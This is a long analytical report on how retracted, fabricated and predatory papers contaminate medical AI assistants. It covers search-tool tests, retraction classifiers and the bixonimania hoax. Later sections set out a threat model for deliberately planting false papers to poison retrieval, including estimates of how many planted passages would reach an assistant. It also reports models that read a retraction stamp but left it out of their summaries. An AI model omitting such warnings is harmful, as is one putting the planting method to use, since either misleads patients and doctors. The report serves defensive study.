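The models' wrong answers often came with the explanation that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Thelwall concludes that the models had only scanned the text for a notice and had not used information from their training. His prompt may have encouraged this, because it told them to answer "from its title and abstract". A prompt that asked for information about the paper from their training might have worked better.

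The models were good at spotting a retraction label when there was one. Thelwall's comparison set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified these correctly in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but the gap between eight in nine and less than one in five is large. A builder can't rely on a model's memory instead of looking up each paper.

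### Passages cut away from their titles

Splitting a text can separate the result from the label in the title, as it might with the abstract of the tavorel trial, and the risk grows with the length of the text. *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (2024) gives the number of passages in the MedRAG collection:

| Source | Documents | Passages | Passages per document |
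|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 23.9 million | 23.9 million | 1 |
| Wikipedia | 6.5 million | 29.9 million | about 5 |
| StatPearls (clinical reference articles) | 9,300 | 301,200 | about 32 |
| Textbooks | 18 | 125,800 | about 7,000 |

Each PubMed abstract in this collection stays in one piece, so a label in the title has a good chance of staying with the result. But if a builder split the full text of a retracted trial into 32 passages, the average for a StatPearls article, "RETRACTED:" might appear in only one of them, and a question about side effects would probably retrieve one of the other 31.

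### Two rounds of tests on academic search assistants

In June 2025, the academic librarian Aaron Tay tested how search assistants for researchers handle retracted papers. He ran two rounds, each with one paper, and reports both in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. The first paper was a non-biomedical 2020 study in *Nature Communications* about informal mentoring of young scientists. Its retraction was famous, and critics had discussed it in other journal articles. The second paper was also from 2020, but its retraction in June 2021 attracted only a Retraction Watch post and a short PubPeer comment linking to that post. In the first round, Tay turned the first paper's title into a question and put it to each tool.

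| Tool | Famous retraction | Quiet retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research | Warned | Warned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warned | Used the paper without a warning |
| Elicit | Warned | Did not find the paper |
| Undermind | Used the paper without a warning | Warned |
| Primo Research Assistant | Used the paper without a warning | Used the paper without a warning |
| SciSpace | Used the paper without a warning | Found the paper only after repeated filtering |
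| scite Assistant | Used the paper without a warning | Used the paper only when forced to |
| Scopus AI | Left the paper out | Not reported |

Of the six specialised assistants that Tay tried on the quiet retraction, only Undermind gave a warning. Ai2 ScholarQA probably picked up the famous retraction from other papers that discussed it, but no papers discussed the quiet one. The two Deep Research tools, which search the whole web, found the Retraction Watch post.

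Undermind missed the famous retraction, despite years of public criticism of the paper, but caught the less publicized one. Tay compared the reference lists in its two reports and found a likely reason. Undermind's record for the less publicized paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, and its record for the famous paper did not.

The lesser-known paper was also surprisingly hard to find. SciSpace showed it only after Tay filtered by year and journal. scite Assistant did not use it until he built a custom collection containing it, although scite's ordinary search listed it as retracted. Tay suggests that some tools rank retracted papers lower, and that the famous paper overcame this penalty because it had more than 40 citations. If so, the penalty has the least effect on the most cited papers. But Tay calls this speculation, and Elicit's index may simply not have included the lesser-known paper.

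These tests were small, with two papers and one librarian, and the products have probably changed since. They are better evidence of how a warning gets lost than of how often that happens.

### When the model has the warning and leaves it out

Tay also uploaded PDFs of a retracted paper and asked for a summary. ChatGPT (running o3), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's NotebookLM, scite Assistant, Elicit and SciSpace all summarised the version without a retraction stamp and gave no warning. This is understandable for a tool that reads only the file, but ChatGPT could have looked the paper up on the web.

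Tay notes that even a "RETRACTED" stamp in large letters across the page often made no difference unless he asked directly whether the paper was retracted. When asking worked, the software must have been able to read the stamp, and the model had left it out because the request was for a summary. A doctor who uploads a trial and asks for the main findings is also requesting a summary.

Leaving out context is a wider problem with AI summaries. Wong et al., in *Position*, analysed many queries about disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures, and found that retrieval-based systems tend to strip facts of their context and omit critical sources. *Dead Science Walking* cites a study in which AI summaries of research overgeneralised the claims in 26% to 73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as human summaries. Neither result is about retractions, but a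 retraction is also context that a shorter answer can leave out.

### Why second-hand claims pass every check

A retraction check usually compares the DOI of each paper the search returns against a list of retracted papers. It would catch the hypothetical tavorel trial but not the 2022 review that repeats the trial's 40% figure, because every database correctly lists the review as an ordinary paper. The false claim would therefore still reach the user, even though the check worked as designed.

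The text of the review is unlikely to help either. Hsiao and Schneider found that papers citing a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. Papers published before the retraction could not have mentioned it. The 2015 immunology paper that ChatGPT recommended to McIntosh and Agrawal had 529 citations, and 469 of them predated its retraction in 2024.

When a paper is retracted, nobody is responsible for alerting those whose work cites it. Enago's *Why Retractions Don't Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, a blog post from a company that sells editing services, tracked 152 papers retracted in June 2025 for serious problems such as fabricated data. Forty-six of them were cited another 204 times after retraction, and journals later retracted only two of the citing papers. Most of the others may not deserve retraction, since a single bad reference rarely ruins a paper. They could still use an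 editorial note, but a check of ten of the most heavily re-cited cases found none. NISO suggests that publishers, where feasible, inform those responsible for works that rely heavily on a retracted paper, such as meta-analyses.

Wikipedia is another source of second-hand claims. It supplies more passages to the MedRAG collection than PubMed does, and *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) identified 1,181 pairs of a retracted paper and a Wikipedia page that had cited it. Some of those pages cite the paper because it was retracted, and others may have been fixed since. A retraction check based on DOIs would not cover Wikipedia pages, because they are not journal articles.

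Some library searches, such as the University of Stirling's, now flag articles that cite retracted research as well as the retracted articles themselves. This would flag the tavorel review if it cites the trial, but not a paper that took the 40% figure from the review. It would also flag many sound papers that mention a retracted study only in passing.

### How small losses add up

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how few warnings might reach the answer. Suppose 1,000 answers each rely directly on a different fabricated trial, and each step needed to deliver a warning works 80% of the time.

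| Step | Answers that could still include a warning |
|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 |
| The journal has retracted the trial | 800 |
| The database has labelled it | 640 |
| The assistant's copy is recent enough to include the label | 512 |
| The builder kept the label when copying the record | 410 |
| The label is attached to the passage that the model reads | 328 |
| The model mentions the retraction | 262 |

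Each step fails at most a fifth of the time, but only 262 of the 1,000 answers, about a quarter, include a warning. Making any one step perfect would raise that number to only 328. If half of the answers took the claim from a later review instead of the trial itself, the number of warnings would fall from 262 to 131.

Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a label that survives one step is no more likely than any other to survive the next. *Dead Science Walking* gives a similar caution about its own calculation of how bias builds up in automated research. The assumption is probably wrong for retractions, because the label for a famous retraction is more likely to survive each step.

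Suppose that half of the trials are famous and get through each step 95% of the time, while the other half are obscure and get through 65% of the time. The average at each step is still 80%, but the totals change:

famous trials: 0.95⁶ = 74% of answers include a warning

obscure trials: 0.65⁶ = 8% of answers include a warning

Overall, 41% of the answers now include a warning, up from 26%, but nearly all the warnings concern trials that many doctors already know to distrust. Someone asking about an obscure drug like tavorel would see a warning about 8% of the time.

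## Can an assistant recognise a bad paper that has never been retracted?

A retraction check can't catch papers that no journal has retracted, which include most suspected paper-mill products and probably nearly everything in predatory journals. To avoid these papers, an assistant would have to judge the text or use information about the journal and the authors. General-purpose models have done poorly at this in the few published tests. Programs trained for the task do better, but they also flag many genuine papers.

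Nobody appears to have published a count of how often medical assistants cite predatory journals or unretracted paper-mill articles, though a few studies come close.

### What assistants cite

The closest thing to a direct audit is *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which examined all 4,979 references in the product's answers to 150 standard prompts. None was confirmed to be invented, and most of the papers were recent and high-impact, so OpenEvidence probably doesn't cite predatory journals often. But mill papers also get into high-impact journals, as the BMJ cancer classifier's results suggest, and journals have had the least time to investigate recent papers. The product favours both kinds of source. According to OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?*, its reference lists highlight papers that are highly relevant,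 from top journals or new.

There is little other research on OpenEvidence, although the company says over 40% of US physicians consult its product daily. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review with searches up to January 2026, found eleven studies of the product.

Audits of other tools mostly check whether a reference exists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models' references were real and their details correct, but did not assess the journals. Tay writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that academic search tools have largely solved the problem of invented references. Confirming that a reference exists doesn't help with mill papers, which are real publications.

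The data for a better audit are already public. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes a list of the papers that its research assistant, Asta, cites most often, based on 113,000 queries and about 4 million citations. An auditor could compare it with a list of predatory journals, or run the cancer classifier on its cancer papers. Anyone auditing Asta with new questions would need to ask each one several times. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation twice, four days apart. The reports cited about 26 papers on average in the first round and 27 in the second, but the same question often produced a noticeably different list.

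Predatory journals may have an advantage in search because their articles are usually free to read. *Peer-reviewed by human experts* examined a review article written by AI and found that 52 of its 62 citations (84%) led to open-access sources. This is a single review, and many excellent journals are also open access.

Chatbots that search the web also cite many sources that are not research. For a study described in Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% went to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 24% for ChatGPT, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Source quality therefore varied widely between chatbots, and the quality of the journals they cite may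 vary too.

### Predatory and hijacked journals

A hijacked journal is a fake website that uses a real journal's name to collect fees from authors. In *Benchmarking AI chatbots*, Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025) tested seven chatbots on 31 hijacked medical journals and their genuine counterparts. The chatbots could explain what a hijacked journal is but could not reliably tell hijacked journals from real ones. Copilot did best but still made mistakes. Hegedűs and colleagues warn that chatbots may accidentally promote hijacked journals.

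*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* reports that at least two of the references GPT-3.5 made up named journals from publishers identified as predatory.

A model that reads an abstract without the journal's name often can't recall which journal published it. In *What do LLMs know about journal articles*, even ChatGPT 4.1 could identify the journal for only a small majority of the year's most cited papers. A builder who wants the model to consider the journal's reputation therefore has to provide the journal's name.

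Specialised programs can estimate a journal's reputation without reading any papers. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* describes an analysis of 15,000 journals. The dubious ones tended to publish unusually many articles, and their authors tended to have many affiliations and to cite themselves often. The small model in *A Method for Identifying Predatory Journals Driven by Large Language Models* beat general-purpose models after training on 398 examples, but was still wrong about one time in four.

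Filtering out predatory journals would also leave the claims that other papers have taken from them. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* cites a study of 6,302 predatory articles that found 157 systematic reviews had cited 120 of them. Of those reviews, 137 appeared in reputable journals.

### Fabricated papers on Google Scholar

Google Scholar lists fabricated papers alongside ordinary research. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* searched it for two phrases that earlier versions of ChatGPT produced, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers. The researchers read them and judged that 139 involved deceptive or undisclosed use of ChatGPT or a similar tool.

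Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main scholarly indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, and the rest were student papers and working papers. Twenty were about health, and copies of them were available at 46 web addresses. If a journal retracted one, the other copies would probably stay online without being marked as retracted.

These are only the papers whose authors forgot to delete a giveaway sentence, so the true number must be higher. The study shows that an assistant that searches the web could find them, but not that any chatbot has cited them. More such papers would be easy to publish. *Predatory Publication of AI-Generated Research Papers* sent five papers written by ChatGPT to 256 suspected predatory journals, and 55 accepted or published them.

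### Misleading and contradictory passages

Retrieving a bad paper would matter less if the model could stick to a correct answer anyway. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, about half of them true, and 16,331 documents from Reddit. Each system judged the claims with no documents, with documents from its own search, and with documents that the team had already matched to each claim. Every system did worse with documents than without, and the matched documents lowered performance the most.

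Some of this follows from how the team built the dataset. They labelled a document as misleading if it led a language model to the wrong verdict, and such documents are likely to mislead other models too. Only 11% of the documents were misleading, while 72.5% were irrelevant, and irrelevant text can also lower accuracy.

It is hard to say whether medical assistants would do better or worse. A Reddit post looks much less authoritative than a journal abstract, so a model might be less easily misled by it. Models also have a lot of information about presidential candidates but much less about an obscure drug like tavorel, the hypothetical kidney drug, so they would have little with which to check a false claim about it.

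For a test in *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) took 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia and wrote six questions about each, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects. They took the correct answers from official patient leaflets. They then searched PubMed for abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and kept up to 20 per question, though they found none for 402 of the medicines.

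A program scored how much the abstracts for each question contradicted one another. It paired sentences with similar meanings and estimated the probability that the two conflicted. The highest probability became the score for that pair of abstracts. Each abstract's own score was its average against the rest:

contradiction score = sum of scores against the other abstracts ÷ number of other abstracts

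Javadi and colleagues had five language models answer questions using five abstracts at a time. The abstracts were either the most similar to the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory. They report that contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent.

The abstracts came from ordinary research, and many of the conflicts probably arose because medical advice changed over 50 years. The study therefore shows that models handle conflicting abstracts badly, whatever the cause of the conflict. A fabricated paper that contradicts genuine ones would cause the same problem.

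A contradiction score could also help to find such a paper. In the tavorel example, the fabricated trial reports a large benefit and the three genuine trials find none, so the fabricated trial should get the highest score. But the score only identifies the paper that disagrees most with the others. If a mill had produced four papers like the fabricated one and there was only one genuine trial, the genuine trial would get the highest score.

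### Which studies chatbots choose

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the studies that chatbots cite with those that expert reviewers choose. The expert choices came from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. Each review lists the studies it included and those it considered but excluded. The researchers turned 20 Cochrane reviews from 2026 into questions for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5. They posed as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and asked each chatbot every question four times in each role, which produced 720 answers.

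On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the included studies and 5.0% of the excluded ones. ChatGPT cited 63% of the included studies, Claude 37% and Gemini 17%. The difference between roles was smaller, with 43% of the included studies cited for the researcher and 36% for the patient.

The 5.0% doesn't measure how often chatbots cite bad papers, because Cochrane reviewers usually exclude a study for not fitting the question. It may have tested the wrong patients or the wrong comparison, or had no control group. Reviewers seldom exclude a study for fraud. Excluded studies can be excellent, and the hundreds of reviews that pooled retracted trials show that reviewers can include fabricated ones.

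The 5.0% is the average share of excluded studies that an answer cited, not the share of citations that went to excluded studies. If a review included 10 studies and excluded 40, an answer would, at the average rates, cite about four of the 10 and two of the 40. A third of those citations would then be to excluded studies.

The result about trial size is more relevant to fabricated papers. Liu and colleagues tested whether sample size, publication year, citations per year and open access predicted which studies the chatbots cited. Only sample size did, and each doubling raised the odds of being cited by 50%. Preferring large trials makes sense when they are genuine, but someone inventing a trial can make up as many patients as they like. The fabricated tavorel trial has 240 patients, which is two doublings of the 60 in each of two genuine trials, so its odds of being cited would be 1.5 ×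 1.5 = 2.25 times theirs.

Open access made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring about predatory journals, though Cochrane's lists probably contain few of their articles.

Tools that grade evidence may have a similar weakness. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which scores the certainty of the research it cites. It adapts GRADE, the method behind guidelines from the World Health Organization and Cochrane (Pennic, 2026). This should help doctors distinguish a small observational study from a randomised, blinded trial. But a paper can describe randomisation and blinding that never happened, so a well-written fake might get a good grade.

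### A program trained to spot risky papers

Some researchers have trained models specifically to predict retractions. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, collected 12,192 PubMed records, including both retracted and non-retracted papers. They built their system in three steps:

1. They added ratings of reputation to each title and abstract. These covered how often other researchers cite the authors and their institutions, and how highly the journal ranks.
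2. A large language model wrote an explanation of why each paper did or did not deserve retraction. It was given the right answer and told to argue for it firmly.
3. A smaller model, Llama 3.1, learned from these examples to give both a verdict and an explanation.

They then tested the system on new papers, including papers on four types of cancer that they had kept out of the training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged papers that journals had retracted) and recall (the share of retracted papers that the system flagged):

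F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| System | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Pub-Guard-LLM | 76.2 |
| BioLinkBERT, trained on the same task | 66.9 |
| Pub-Guard-LLM without reputation ratings | 66.5 |
| Bio-Llama, not trained on the task | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1, not trained on the task | 36.6 |
| OpenScholar, not trained on the task | 16.9 |

About 31% of the papers in an average test set were retracted, so a program that flagged every paper would score about 47. The best untrained model scored barely higher. OpenScholar did far worse, even though its developers designed it to answer questions from scientific papers. Chen and colleagues note that models like these tend to classify every paper as not retracted. Commercial chatbots use much larger models and might do better, but an assistant without special training is closer to the bottom of this table than to the top.

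Reputation ratings raised Pub-Guard-LLM's score by almost ten points but made it less fair. Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts on papers with similar content and found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46% of the 2,192 papers they checked. Of the remedies they tried, giving the model related, legitimate papers for comparison reduced the bias most, but it cut the F1 score to 49.9. Having two models argue for and against each paper kept the F1 score at 73.5 and removed about 30% of the bias cases.

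Even an F1 of 76.2 would produce many false alarms in a normal corpus, where bad papers are much rarer than in the tests. Chen and colleagues' main results give only F1, but if precision and recall were both 76%, the system would wrongly flag about 11% of sound papers. In a corpus of 1,000 papers with 50 from paper mills, it would catch 38 of the 50 but also flag about 100 sound papers, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

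Like the BMJ cancer classifier, the system was trained on retracted papers, so it may miss fakes that look different from those. Chen and colleagues advise against using it to reject manuscripts automatically or accuse anyone of misconduct.

### Asking a model to find errors

An assistant could instead read the whole paper and look for mistakes. Thelwall tried this in 2026 with the three offline models from his test of whether models remember retractions. He gave them articles from eight journals run by MDPI, an open-access publisher, and asked whether each article contained clear errors in its research methods. He told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about.

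| Model | *Humanities* | *Molecules* | *Healthcare* | *Sustainability* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 58% | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of articles with "clear errors" among those for which the model gave a usable answer. The result depended more on the model than on the journal, which suggests the models were mostly not responding to real differences in quality.

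A manual check of 30 articles supports this. Some of the reported errors were not errors, and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" in place of "decreasing". Two were plausible but too complex to confirm.

A warning that appears on almost every paper carries almost no information. GPT OSS reported clear errors in 94% of the *Healthcare* articles. Suppose that 5% of papers are fabricated, that the model finds errors in all of them, and that it finds errors in 94% of the others. The chance that a flagged paper is fabricated is then

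0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.94) = 5.3%

which is hardly more than the 5% chance before the check.

The wording of the question seems to matter a lot. The same models almost never answered yes when Thelwall asked whether sound papers had been retracted, but nearly always did when he asked about clear errors. All three models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may be much more selective.

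A fake paper need not contain any errors, so even a stronger model could miss it. The investigators who invented the tavorel trial could describe a sensible method and report numbers that add up. The journal retracted their paper because they had no patient records, which a model could not discover by reading the paper.

### Why the giveaways disappear

Odd wording has exposed many fake papers. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac and colleagues (2021) described strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise", and found a concentration of them in one Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Such phrases typically come from software that replaces words with synonyms so that copied text gets past plagiarism checks. A modern language model can rewrite the same text in normal English and keep the technical terms, so a mill that switches to one no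 longer leaves this clue. Cabanac and colleagues already saw better language models as a threat to the scientific literature.

Leftover chatbot phrases were the next clue. *Academ-AI* (2024) documents hundreds of papers with apparent signs of undeclared AI text, such as "as an AI language model". About one in five were published by a major publisher with an explicit policy against such text. This clue is even easier to remove, because the author only has to read the paper before submitting it.

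AI-written prose is no longer a reason in itself to suspect a paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, so a detector that flagged them all would flag most honest research. Predatory journals have also become harder to recognise. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that poor language and crude websites are no longer reliable signs, because AI tools can quickly produce a polished site with convincing policies.

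Invented references are a newer clue, and an assistant could detect them by looking up each reference in a paper. CIDRAP reports that the Columbia University audit of PubMed Central found patterns in invented references consistent with paper mills. Invented references are still rare despite their recent rise, so this check would miss most bad papers. A mill can also run the same check before it submits a paper.

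Even a well-written paper from a mill may reuse a photograph from another paper or attribute a sequence to the wrong gene. An assistant that searches only abstracts would miss both problems.

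## What does accidental contamination reveal about deliberate planting?

As far as anyone knows, nobody wrote the papers described so far to mislead an AI system. They still got into the databases, and assistants repeated claims from some of them, so false papers planted on purpose would probably work too. In 2024 a Swedish researcher planted false papers about an eye disease that does not exist, and chatbots described the disease as real. Her experiment is good evidence that planting can work, but it tested a much easier case than most medical questions.

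### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed while teaching students about language models that few of them knew where the training text comes from. She wanted an example she could follow through the whole system, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. So she made up bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink and sore. The name was a clue that the condition was fake, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. Her team consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk of harm low.

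The team published two blog posts on Medium in March 2024, then two preprints on Preprints.org on 26 April and 6 May. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. At least one of the papers contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

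The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in which 50 "made-up individuals" spent 6 to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks. It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Other clues take some knowledge to spot. The lamp's wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red. Some participants have skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which only goes from I to VI. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those supposedly date from 2023, before anyone had used the word.

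Within weeks, chatbots began describing the disease as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

In November *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal from Springer Nature, published a paper that repeated the false claim. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients at an Indian hospital who had dark skin around the eyes. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of this darkening and cites a fake preprint. A disease caused by screens would help to explain the paper's finding that patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild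 cases.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026 after an inquiry from the journal *Nature*, according to the newsletter aicentral's *Bixonimania*. Both preprints and the blog posts were also gone by 13 April, according to L'Indipendente's *Bixonimania, la malattia inesistente* (2026). According to the news site Futurism, ChatGPT's response to *Nature* in March described bixonimania as probably a made-up label, but a response a few days later described the disease as real.

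### No counts and no comparison

Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports how many questions the team asked or what share of the answers mentioned bixonimania. The quoted answers show that several chatbots repeated the claim, but not how often.

Osmanovic Thunström's account suggests that someone who only described symptoms to the chatbot would rarely have heard of bixonimania. When she mentioned pink eyelids, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She had to rule those out, say that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen, and bring up blue-light glasses. Even then, it went through other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, before it mentioned bixonimania. Some of the other answers came from asking about the disease by name, which already assumes that it exists.

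A popular thread on social media claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day, which is unrelated to the disease. In *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists the bixonimania case as an incident that caused harm but does not give the number of people misled.

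The published accounts also don't mention a comparison with an invented disease that the team had not written about. Chatbots sometimes make up an answer when they have no information, so one might have described a "rare condition" whatever name it was given. Gemini's mention of blue light suggests it had found the posts, unless the question supplied that detail.

It is also unclear how the claim reached the chatbots, but they probably found it by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, in particular Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But developers usually release a model months after they stop collecting its training text, and the chatbots' answers came within weeks. For most of April only the blog posts were online, so the earliest answers may have drawn on those alone and not on the preprints.

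The experiment is therefore more relevant to how medical assistants search than to how they are trained. However, the chatbots were all general-purpose, and an assistant that searched only PubMed abstracts could not have found a post on Medium.

### The inference in five parts

The researchers behind *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* argue directly from accident to intent. Having found carelessly made papers in many archives and repositories, they warn of "evidence hacking", by which they mean coordinated, malicious manipulation of the evidence that society relies on. The argument depends on five things being true of unreliable papers:

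1. Entry: they get into the collections that assistants search.
2. Persistence: they stay there for a long time, often with no visible warning.
3. Retrieval: searches return them.
4. Trust: models repeat what they claim.
5. Amplification: later papers cite them, which spreads the claim and makes it look better supported.

If papers that nobody aimed at AI have these effects, papers written to influence AI should be at least as effective. The accidental cases support some parts of this argument much better than others.

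### Entry

It is clearly possible to get a false paper into some collection. Journals and databases do not screen for intent, and it is hard to see how they could, because a planted paper may look exactly like a mill product. The editors of Preprints.org describe their check as a basic screening that mostly concerns publication ethics in their response to the hoax, *Preprints in the Age of AI* (15 April 2026). They have examined authors more closely since 2024, so the same hoax might fail there today. Google Scholar's inclusion rules are mainly technical, and any author can upload a paper for it to index.

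Even authors who do not exist can get into the literature. Language models tend to give fictional experts the same few names, often in the same pairs. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found one such pair, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, across hundreds of AI-generated documents, in roles that included astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors.

Accidental contamination reveals less about how easily someone could place a *particular* claim in a respectable journal. A mill's customers only need a publication that counts towards promotion, so one topic or journal is often as good as another. Someone who wants to change the answer to a specific medical question has much less choice of either. The mills' fees would not deter a company or a government, but money does not guarantee that a chosen journal will accept a chosen claim. The databases contain only accepted papers,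 so they can't be used to estimate the odds of acceptance.

By luck, the bixonimania team never had to persuade a journal's reviewers that the disease was real. Banchhor and colleagues brought it into PubMed Central by mentioning it in one sentence of a paper about something else.

### Persistence

The two preprints stayed online for almost two years, although one acknowledged a foundation named after a cartoon villain, and the *Cureus* paper stood for 16 months. Both periods ended only when *Nature* took an interest. Ordinary contamination often lasts longer, and its retraction labels don't reach the reader.

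Another medical joke did not stay in the literature as long. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report about a man with no symptoms whose heart was in his abdomen. People who investigate suspect papers thought the images came from a 2015 April Fools' article about "Tin Man syndrome". Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about the report on 15 August, and the journal retracted it a week later, along with five others by the same corresponding author. Nobody had cited any of the six.

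Publishing a paper leaves traces that an anonymous web page does not. The images exposed the Tin Man report, and the journal's editor then noticed outdated affiliations and authors with no public record. Someone planting a paper deliberately would have to worry about all of these, whereas a mill's customers mostly need the paper to go undetected until they are next promoted.

But a trace can show that a paper is fake without showing who faked it. The corresponding author of the Tin Man report eventually accepted that the case was fake, but said an outsider had supplied the documents as a trap. If that is true, the journal removed the paper without anyone naming the culprit.

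The known cases are also a biased sample. Osmanovic Thunström publicly disclosed what she had done, but a malicious author would keep quiet. If a journal later retracted the malicious paper, it would probably be recorded as just another fabricated study. The small number of confirmed plants in the medical literature is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

### Retrieval

The accidental cases are least informative about retrieval, because the papers an assistant finds depend so much on the question. Many mill papers describe laboratory work on genes and tumour cells. They could mislead a cancer biologist, but an assistant is unlikely to retrieve one for a patient asking about blood pressure tablets. Someone planting a paper would start from the patient's question, so accidental contamination probably understates the danger in this respect.

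Competition has the opposite effect. A false claim about a well-studied drug competes with many sound passages, while a claim about an invented disease has no competition. Suppose an assistant reads ten passages per question, someone has planted four false passages in the literature, and the search is equally likely to select any passage on the exact point, whether false or sound.

| Question about | Sound passages on the point | Planted passages | Average number planted among the ten | Chance of at least one |
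|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented disease | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| An obscure drug | 16 | 4 | 2 | 96% |
| A well-studied drug | 1,996 | 4 | 0.02 | 2% |

For the obscure drug, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten passages from 20, and 8,008 of them contain only sound ones. The chance of at least one planted passage is therefore

1 − 8,008 ÷ 184,756 = 96%

For the invented disease, the other six passages are about eyelids in general. None of them contradicts the false claim, because researchers don't publish papers to refute a disease they have never heard of. For the obscure drug, about eight of the ten passages would be sound, and the model could detect the disagreement. Someone would have to plant 499 passages to get the same two places in ten for the well-studied drug.

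A real search ranks papers instead of drawing them at random, so it could favour a planted passage that fits the question unusually well, or a fabricated trial with an impressive number of patients. A determined author might therefore exceed the 2% baseline.

Osmanovic Thunström's questions covered both ends of the table. When she described sore, pink eyelids, bixonimania came last, behind conjunctivitis and allergies. Each detail she added about screens and blue light left it with fewer competitors, and asking for the disease by name left it with none. A Wikipedia page has since filled that gap by identifying bixonimania as a hoax, and several chatbots have corrected their answers.

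Research on political propaganda suggests the same. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined claims that Russian propagandists were flooding the web to influence chatbots. They put 13 prompts about pro-Kremlin stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that chatbots can end up at such sites when credible sources have not covered a topic, a gap known as a data void.

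This study was small, and its conclusion is disputed. An article on the law and security site Lawfare also treats data voids as important but describes some of the false stories as deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The two views are compatible, because a propagandist can look for a void or create one by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had time to check. Medicine also has many natural voids, including rare diseases, new drugs and unusual combinations of treatments.

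### Trust

Tests with retracted studies found that models repeat false claims from papers that look respectable. The bixonimania case seems to go further, since chatbots treated the disease as real even though its inventors had all but admitted making it up. People often conclude that a model that accepts this would accept any claim.

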